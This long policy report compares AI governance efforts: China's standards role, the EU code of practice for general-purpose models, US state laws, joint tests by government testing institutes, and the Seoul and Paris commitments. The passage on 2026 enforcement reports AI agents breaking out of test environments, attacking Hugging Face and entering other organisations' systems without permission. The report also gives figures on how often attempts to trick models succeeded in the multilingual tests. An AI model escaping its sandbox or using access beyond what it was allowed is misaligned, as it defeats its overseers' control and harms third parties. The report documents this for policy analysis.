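China's government directs its standards work. Its guide to AI standardisation, in a translation from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, sets a goal of seizing opportunities in the AI industry and calls for coordination of the "research, formulation, implementation, and internationalization of standards". China's nearly 400 registered experts outnumber the roughly 250 people from all countries at the Singapore meeting. A country with that many experts can be present at the start of almost every project, when the firms in Büthe and Mattli's survey had most influence.

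Other governments also support standards work, though on a smaller scale. South Korea's science ministry paid for the research behind Part 1 of the data quality series, under a programme meant to get ahead on the standards agenda and train opinion leaders. Singapore's testing proposal builds on a toolkit that its media regulator developed. State support alone is therefore not evidence of undue influence, unless it counts as such for every country that provides it.

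Better evidence of Chinese influence would be a clause that serves Chinese state or commercial interests and that other members had resisted. ISO/IEC 5259-4 is unlikely to contain one, because checking labels and disposing of old data give Chinese companies no obvious advantage over German ones. American companies reportedly pushed for the international text in the one documented case where such a text might have weakened a European requirement. However, SC 42's working drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot compare what Chinese experts first proposed with what the committee published.

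The evidence does support the more modest claim that state backing gets China more projects, more editors and more publicity. It may also determine which subjects SC 42 takes up. That would matter even if the texts were unbiased, because experts who spend three years on smart cities can't use that time to work on tests for dangerous capabilities.

The market regulator says that China and several other countries have drafted an international guide to the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and deliberately corrupted models. This will be a harder test than a data quality process, because the guide has to define which outputs count as harmful. If it includes political content from TC260's list of 31 risks, ten countries voting together could keep it from becoming an international standard.

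## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, before any standards committee had written accompanying standards. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and other firms build them into their products. Every developer must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The AI Act treats the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

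### Why the EU did not wait for standards

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. Even a wider request would have produced standards too late. Torchio and Goodger (2025) write in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a paper for the European Policy Centre think tank, that the two bodies need up to three years. The Act instead provided for a code of practice by 2 May 2025. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter delivered it on 10 July, ten weeks late but only nine months after their appointment, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a possible bridge until harmonised standards exist.

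The code was published before the duties for general-purpose models began. Haggard and McKinney (2026) point out in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* that the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but left those for general-purpose models intact.

A code is quicker partly because fewer people have to agree to it. An EU regulation governs how standards bodies work, but no EU law sets out how to draw up a code, so Torchio and Goodger conclude that the Commission has a lot of discretion. Neither the national standards bodies nor the European Parliament vote on it. Only the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to approve the final text.

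Signing the code brings less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. The European Commission says that only harmonised standards offer a presumption of conformity, although CSET describes the code as offering one too. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

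The main benefit of signing is practical, because a signatory can show compliance by pointing to a text that the Commission has already endorsed. A developer that doesn't sign must prove its compliance some other way and may face closer scrutiny, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Torchio and Goodger report that the Commission's AI Office also promised signatories a one-year grace period for new models and more leniency over fines. The grace period made little difference, since the Commission could not fine any of these developers before August 2026.

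### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the code of practice. The experts were not allowed to have a financial interest in the outcome. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits more than 1,000 stakeholders with contributing. That figure probably overstates how many participated actively. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, reports that over 1,000 expressed interest and that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions and the survey on the first draft drew 354.

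The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Each had fewer formal commitments than the last. For models with systemic risk, the second draft had 19, the third had 16 and the final text has ten. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped the performance indicators that the AI Office could have used to track each measure. But the number of commitments is a poor guide to strictness, because the experts merged some and moved others into appendices.

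### Three requirements from draft to draft

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of systemic risks | For "potential consideration" | An example that developers must consider |
| Outside evaluation | A separate commitment | Harder to avoid | Required, with two exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | A separate commitment | Apparently weaker | An example of good practice |

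The code's list of systemic risks determines what developers have to test for. The first draft named six. The second split them into a compulsory list, which included nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and an optional list of "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights or the environment. Discrimination stayed on the compulsory list. Google and Microsoft then sent EU governments papers that used identical wording to ask for discrimination to be removed from that list, and the third draft made it optional.

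Torchio and Goodger welcome the final text for no longer ranking systemic risks, but it still ranks them in a sense, because every signatory must assess four specified risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, the developer works through five broad types and decides for itself which ones are systemic. It must consider non-discrimination, among other examples, and describe its reasoning to the AI Office.

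A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a new model marked down women's CVs, its developer could argue that much weaker models did the same years ago, so the risk is not specific to advanced ones. Responsibility would then rest mainly with the seller of the hiring tool, whose duties do not start until December 2027. The final text is therefore weaker on discrimination than the second draft, though somewhat stronger than the third.

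The requirements for outside evaluation became stricter, even though industry bodies had called the third draft's version "burdensome", as Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reports. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the third draft was considerably diluted overall but welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from independent assessment. The think tank interface proposed making such assessment the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

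The final text comes close to what interface argued for. Qualified outsiders must evaluate a model before release unless it is similar to one that has already passed, or the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The text gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Industry clearly did not get what it wanted, though the match does not prove that interface persuaded the experts.

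The first exception would usually cover a smaller, cheaper version of a tested model, but not a more capable successor. After release, developers must also give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

The final text weakened whistleblower protection most. It still lists not retaliating against staff who report risks to the authorities, but only as one of seven examples of a "healthy risk culture", and signatories need not follow every example. Torchio and Goodger say the final text removed the protection, which is slightly too strong. The EU's separate whistleblower law still protects staff in the EU.

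The code's treatment of discrimination and whistleblowing is what one would expect if companies had captured the process, but its treatment of outside evaluation is not. This may be because the experts cared most about catastrophic risks, for which outside evaluation matters most. Several had worked on those risks for years, so they may have been more willing to give way on discrimination.

The code also leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, much as the draft standard on risk management does. For each of the four specified risks, a developer must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and justify them to the AI Office. If the developer judges the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk. An outside evaluator makes it harder for the developer to understate the risk, as banks did under Basel II, unless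 the developer has set the tiers too high.

### Complaints from both sides

Corporate Europe Observatory's main complaint is that companies that develop models had their own workshops with the chairs, which the other 350 or so organisations could not attend. Nearly half of the companies invited were American. Sources told the investigators that the excluded organisations never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

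Participants in the working group meetings had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool. Others could vote for them there, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which campaigns for free expression, said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

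The group also objects to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a partnership award from Microsoft, and the think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. Insiders said the consultants collected questions and summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem.

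The Commission did not reply before the investigation came out. The chairs had already disclosed the workshops for developers in the second draft, as part of a process they were trying to make "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* announced more workshops for developers and member states, and said the chairs planned some for civil society and firms that build on the models. Neither statement explains why the developers' workshops came first.

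Some private meetings were arguably reasonable, since a company is unlikely to discuss its security weaknesses in front of 400 organisations. This does not justify withholding minutes, because the AI Office could have removed anything sensitive from them. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise in which the Commission let in civil society, which the AI Act did not require, and gave developers direct access in return. Torchio and Goodger think that the Commission mostly handled the process well, but that it became less open around the time of the third draft.

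Google complained of the opposite problem, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Other stakeholders did heavily outnumber developers, but they had no similar advantage in time with the people writing the text.

Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued in papers that its requirements went beyond the AI Act. The American government also pressed the Commission in a letter, calling the code excessively burdensome. The companies' complaint has some merit on outside evaluation, because the Act requires developers to evaluate their models but not to have outsiders do it. The complaint is weaker for incident reports. The Act already requires these "without undue delay", and the code helps developers comply by setting deadlines of two to fifteen days.

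A company that thinks the code goes too far can also refuse to sign.

### Who signed and what has followed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, while Meta did not sign at all. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI, which it calls X, signed only the chapter on safety and security. xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Its choice is consistent with what an insider told Corporate Europe Observatory, that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing" compared with its resistance to the copyright measures.

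On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine these developers. In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had then disclosed that three of its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

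Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which seems to be the day the Commission confirmed them.

In one set of requests, the Commission asked developers of advanced models, which it has not named, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The news site Arab48 reports that these included Chinese companies. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks the same 3% fine as one that breaches the Act's other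 duties.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or formal finding against any model developer under these rules.

It can also evaluate a model itself, order changes or restrict sales in the EU. It is building its own secure test environments for these evaluations, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Staffing will limit how many models it can examine. The AI Office has 145 people, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission has asked for 38 more. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three non-profits argue that the most demanding duties still rely on what developers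 declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in the law. Zhang Ying, a legal commentator writing on the Chinese site Huxiu, points out that the Act's duties depend on a developer placing a model on the market, and that the definition leaves out models used only for research or development before then. The models in that attack were still in testing. OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but another developer might argue that it had no duty to. Signatories of the code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but their full report is not due until they release the model. Ten months before the attack, Torchio and Goodger had recommended earlier, interim reports.

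### California and New York

Two American states have adopted laws with much the same structure. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. It places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

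| Duty | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Not required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outsiders | Not required |
| First report of a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Publication of the safety framework | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risks | The framework itself, with redactions | The framework itself, with redactions |

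New York's deadline looks stricter than most of the European ones, but the code covers more kinds of harm. A signatory whose chatbot contributed to one user's death would have ten days to report it to the AI Office. California's law mainly covers catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and would probably not require a report.

California is stricter on publication and gives stronger legal protection to employees who work on these risks and blow the whistle. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which partly fills the gap Zhang describes. State fines are much smaller than the EU's. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of $600 million, but at most $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation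 in New York.

Much of what the state laws share with the European code is older than the code, so the similarity may not come from the states copying Europe. Anthropic published a policy tying safeguards to a model's capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. Sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, treats the code's "safety and security frameworks" as another name for these company policies. The Ada Lovelace Institute also found that the code's third draft drew largely on what companies were already doing.

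An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety protocols, outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours and protection for whistleblowers. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, two months before the first draft of the European code appeared. New York's 72-hour deadline matches the one in SB 1047 and none of the deadlines in the code.

The evidence points mostly to shared origins in company policies and earlier American bills, rather than to the states copying Europe. If the states had mainly been copying, they would probably have taken the parts of the code that go furthest beyond company practice. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* identifies two of these, outside evaluation and published summaries. The states did not require outside evaluation. They did require publication, but several companies already published their frameworks voluntarily.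 Europe may still have influenced particular clauses, since legislators in both states could read the drafts.

Europe may have more influence on companies' practices than on state laws, since an outside evaluation that a developer commissions for the EU also benefits customers in California. This would be a small Brussels effect. The evidence for it would be stronger if developers also commissioned such evaluations for models they never release in Europe.

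## The international network of government AI testing institutes

The European code of practice requires outside evaluation of the most capable models but does not prescribe the tests. Two competent evaluators can give the same model the same questions and report different scores. A network of government testing institutes has spent two years investigating why such scores differ.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) calls the institutes "technical organisations" that aim to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks. The members agreed to work on research, testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and helping more countries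 take part (Jackson, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, 2024).

Civil servants carry out this harmonisation without a treaty or a vote by any legislature, and members can ignore any of the network's advice they dislike.

### How a joint test works

The institutes have published three joint tests.

| Date | Models | Subject | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, and general knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
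| February 2025 (multilingual part) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards against five kinds of harm in ten languages | Singapore |
| July 2025 | Unnamed models working as agents, which plan and use software tools | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking | Singapore and UK |

The first joint test was a trial run. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how three institutes gave Llama the same primary-school maths problems. The US institute reported a score of 96.4%, the UK institute 94.8% and the Singaporean institute 89.9%. When the teams compared their code and the model's answers, they found that they had set different limits on how much the model could write and had extracted its final answer in different ways. Once they had fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

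Scores varied more on the reading test, where the model got 73.3 out of 100 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The gap came from differences in prompting, not from a mistake. The American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. The American score was therefore closer to measuring what the model could do with help, and the other two were closer to measuring what it did with little help.

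The second test asked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, set out the steps:

1. The institutes chose two models that anyone can download, and about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model.
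2. They produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, using people and translation software, and native speakers checked the results.
3. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems.
4. A third model graded the answers as acceptable or unacceptable. People at the institutes then graded them too.
5. The institutes compared the languages with each other, and the machine's grades with the human ones.

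The grading model and the human grader disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model's answer mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The grading model accepted this answer because it contained a warning, while the human grader rejected it for helping the user.

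Human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. English usually scored slightly higher than other languages, but on privacy it scored lower than some of them. The largest differences were in attempts to trick the model. In Japan's own runs, these attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Human and machine graders disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones.

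Agents proved harder to test. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one agent behaved safely on 33% to 57% of the fraud and data tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 14% to 35%. With 156 tasks per language, a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks, so small differences between languages mean little. The two grading models disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

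The British-led part of the test varied the settings on hacking exercises. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process made almost no difference. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance but not the other's. The number of attempts mattered more. On 45 of 79 tasks in one set, one of the models succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others, so its score depends heavily on whether one success counts as solving the task. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, adds that the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Some scores were therefore probably too low.

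### What the institutes agreed in 2026

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the eight points of consensus and five open questions that the network published in February 2026. Members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods so that others can repeat it, state how uncertain the result is, and consider different languages and cultures. They could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be.

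The first detailed guidance followed in July, when the network met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's new initials, NAAIMES, is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. Several of its recommendations address problems that the joint tests had exposed. It recommends that evaluators record every setting, run each question several times and check machine graders against human ones on a sample of answers. It also recommends that they refine their instructions on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another, typically 20% to 30% of the total. Otherwise the score may partly reflect how well the evaluator has tailored the instructions to those questions.

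The guidance does not cover adversarial tests of safeguards or the problems specific to testing agents, so much of what the network tested in 2025 falls outside it. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, one of the four topics the members agreed to work on in 2024.

Three members published their own papers alongside it, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole systems instead of models alone, Canada about what evaluators should disclose, and France about what to prioritise when money is short. Guidance on agents should come next. The network has mostly produced advice in 2026, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published joint test after July 2025.

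That advice has no legal force, but it could gain some indirectly. The European code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, so a developer might cite the network's guidance to show the AI Office that its tests meet this requirement. The network's methods could also reach China, which is not a member, through Singapore's proposed SC 42 standard.

### Why shared measurement comes before shared limits

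If the three countries in the first test had agreed to require extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on the reading test, only the United States would have required them for Llama, even though all three were following the agreement. The same thing could happen with a test of a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

The choice of grader can also decide the outcome. In the second test, Japan compared machine and human grades for 400 of one model's answers. The machine accepted 359, or 90%, and people accepted 319, or 80%. If the law required 85%, the model would pass when graded by the machine but fail when graded by people. Banks' own risk estimates undermined Basel II's common minimum in much the same way.

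In September 2026, Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How called for credible and more consistent evaluation as a first step, followed by agreement on when extra safeguards should apply (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

The second step does not follow automatically from the first. After the corrections, the American and Singaporean maths scores differed by only 0.2 points. But a government cannot infer from this agreement how capable a model may become before the state should step in. Setting that threshold, like setting a limit on hiring bias, is a choice about who bears the harm.

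Grading a model's answers already involves choosing which country's law to apply and whose idea of "detailed" to use. Canada's graders noticed that one prompt meant to test copyright violations involved T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping the user was not a violation there. In another case, the models gave similar answers in French and English about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. The institutes can write clearer instructions for graders, but someone still has to make these choices.

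Governments may use imperfect measurement as an excuse to set no limits at all, but they can set limits before the tests improve. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is based on the number of calculations used in training, which is easier to compare than test scores. A government could also allow for measurement error. If competent laboratories' results differ by up to ten points on a test of dangerous knowledge, it could set the limit ten points lower than it otherwise would. This would burden the developers of some harmless models, but that might be justified until the tests improve.

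The network sets no limits. The Paris Declaration of November 2026, published on the Government of the Netherlands' page *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), mentions the network only as a way to make evaluations more comparable and accessible. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), more than 20 leaders want governments to act when models cross defined capability thresholds, and have asked for a possible new UN institution instead of the network.

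### Who sets the agenda

Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did in the three joint tests. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the tests. Kenya graded Kiswahili answers in the second test and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method.

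Canada's similar position shows that national wealth does not fully explain the division of work. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. A central platform also has advantages, since the first test showed that separate set-ups can easily produce different scores. But a country that only translates and grades cannot repeat a test when a new model comes out, or test for a danger that other countries are not worried about.

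The United States took no part in the third test, but it influenced the July guidance, which builds mainly on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency, and refers readers to it throughout. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the network's preliminary consensus reflects many of the American institute's efforts. It also says that American participation should "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". As in JTC 21, the first draft seems to have done much to shape the result, though NIST did at least put its draft out for public comment.

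The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes this to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. Those reasons may explain the new emphasis on measurement, but not the removal of the word "safety". The network probably dropped the word because its two most influential members already had. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its industry consortium in 2026.

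An institute's name is weak evidence of what it does. Hacking and biological weapons are both safety and security concerns, and NIST's renamed consortium still has a group on bias. But the network's stated purpose has shifted. In 2024 its members wanted to reduce risks "in order to minimize harm", while the July guidance opens with building trust and supporting "confident adoption". Subjects such as discrimination may get less attention if the institutes choose tests mainly for national security or to reassure buyers.

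Anyone can download most of the models used in the joint tests, but the institutes depend on companies for access to the newest closed models. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give models before release to two members of the network, the American and British institutes, rather than to the network itself.

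Even Britain's access is uncertain. In September 2026 its institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. That month the White House also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The agreements are voluntary, so a company can end them, and Washington may be able to press it to do so.

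Most countries have no comparable institute and are not members of the network. Kenya is the only African member, and Latin America has none. India is not a member either, although the third test included Hindi and Telugu, two of the three languages in which the machine graders did worst.

The public can see the test methods and many of the results, but cannot match the results to specific models. The report on the second test names the two models without saying which got which score, and the report on the third does not name its models. A hospital choosing between two of these models could learn that one was much safer than the other without being able to tell which.

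## Voluntary commitments by companies and governments, from Hiroshima to Paris

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies promised in Paris to publish evaluation findings in a standard format, which could help a hospital compare two products. Nobody can enforce that promise or two earlier texts on advanced AI: the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 group of rich democracies adopted in 2023, and the commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

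| | Hiroshima code (October 2023) | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Paris Call (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | The G7 governments and the EU | 16 companies, later 20 | At least six governments and ten companies |
| Main duties | Eleven actions on risk, security and openness | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and stop if risks stay above them | Common evaluation methods, disclosure of risks and shutdown mechanisms |
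| Deadline | None for the code; April 2025 for the first reports to the OECD | February 2025 for the frameworks | None |
| Check | A questionnaire that the OECD publishes but does not audit | The companies' own disclosures | None specified |

No parliament voted on any of the three texts, and a company that breaks any of these promises risks little beyond bad publicity unless it has also broken a law or misled its customers.

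### The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments

Under the Hiroshima code, developers of advanced AI should test their models before and after release, publish what the models can and cannot do, share information about incidents and protect the models from theft. They should also help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them. Each country can apply the code in its own way, so it harmonises countries' aims more than their rules.

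Companies do not sign the code, but since February 2025 they have been able to answer a questionnaire about it from the OECD. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the replies. Twenty organisations sent in the first replies that spring.

The Seoul commitments are more specific. The first sixteen signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

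In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Neither the Hiroshima code nor the Paris Call contains such a strong promise. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can keep the promise by choosing ones that its models are unlikely to reach. It may also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or commercial secrets if disclosing them would do more harm than good.

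### The wording of the Paris Call

Most promises in the Paris Call are qualified. The table draws on the full text posted by the Government of the Netherlands.

| Subject | Promise | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|
| Common technical standards | Set up a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | Standards "would" support it, "building on existing frameworks" |
| Publication | Publish findings in a standardised format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings; the repository "could" include test results |
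| Independent evaluation | Developers support evaluation by qualified outsiders | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
| Shutdown | Developers build in ways to stop a model, including during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| Incident reporting | Share timely information on serious incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of this and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
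| Whistleblowers | Governments offer secure and confidential channels | For concerns about "systemic risks", on "reasonable grounds" |

The qualifications weaken the commitment to independent evaluation more than any other. A developer that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that not doing so is its existing practice. In a firmer passage, signatories commit to "ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, backed by independent evaluation. But where authorities have not set or recognised any standards, companies have nothing to comply with. The European code of practice already requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions, so on this point the Paris Call adds little in Europe for companies that signed the code.

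The shutdown duty is the firmest duty the Paris Call places on developers. Its qualification is reasonable, since no company can switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Because the duty covers training and internal use, it would have applied to the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face during testing in July, which the EU's AI Act arguably did not cover. However, developers only have to be able to stop a model, and the Paris Call sets no level of risk at which they must do so. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the signatories share no risk limits.

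The signatories have agreed to little more than further discussion of incidents. The European code gives developers between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, while the Paris Call sets no deadline.

The promise to publish findings is more useful, but the signatories did not say who would design the format, host the repository or decide which findings are sensitive. If each developer decides for itself, it may withhold the results that buyers most need to see.

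The official versions also differ on verification. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list it among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, but Canada's version, posted about an hour before the French one, leaves it out. The difference has little practical effect, because no later clause creates a way to verify anything.

### Who signed in Paris and who did not

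The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society bodies, and notes that the list is being updated. The Dutch list, posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the civil society bodies and one company, Sakana AI of Tokyo.

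The nine governments on the Dutch list are exactly those whose leaders took part in the meeting, judging by the French communiqué quoted in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The Dutch government may have copied a list of participants, or the three extra countries may have signed overnight. Stanciuc counted six governments on the evening of 10 November, hours after the Dutch list appeared, but Global News named Japan among the first to endorse the text. The six are on every list, but it is uncertain whether the other three signed.

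Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Her position is compatible with signing the text, which leaves oversight to national authorities, but it suggests that Japan does not expect common rules soon.

The ten companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Others, such as Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, probably do not build frontier models, so most of the duties on developers would not apply to them. Cohere, a Canadian company, also signed. The Canadian government had recently announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, so it has a financial reason to keep the rules light.

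The French presidency presented the call as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. Companies had already made commitments in Seoul, but governments and companies had not signed the same list of duties there.

The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that it had also refused to sign the declaration of the February 2025 Paris summit, where Vice President J.D. Vance warned against "excessive regulation". China did sign that declaration, so a general dislike of such texts does not explain its absence in November 2026. It may not have been part of the discussions, as the French presidency named no Chinese leader among the participants. The list of participants also included no official representative of the European Union,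 according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, although the EU can fine most of these developers.

Google and Meta had signed in Seoul, but neither signed in Paris. Google's absence is more surprising than Meta's, because Google accepted the European code, which has stricter terms, while Meta refused it. Without the two companies, the promised repository could leave out some of the models that buyers most want to compare.

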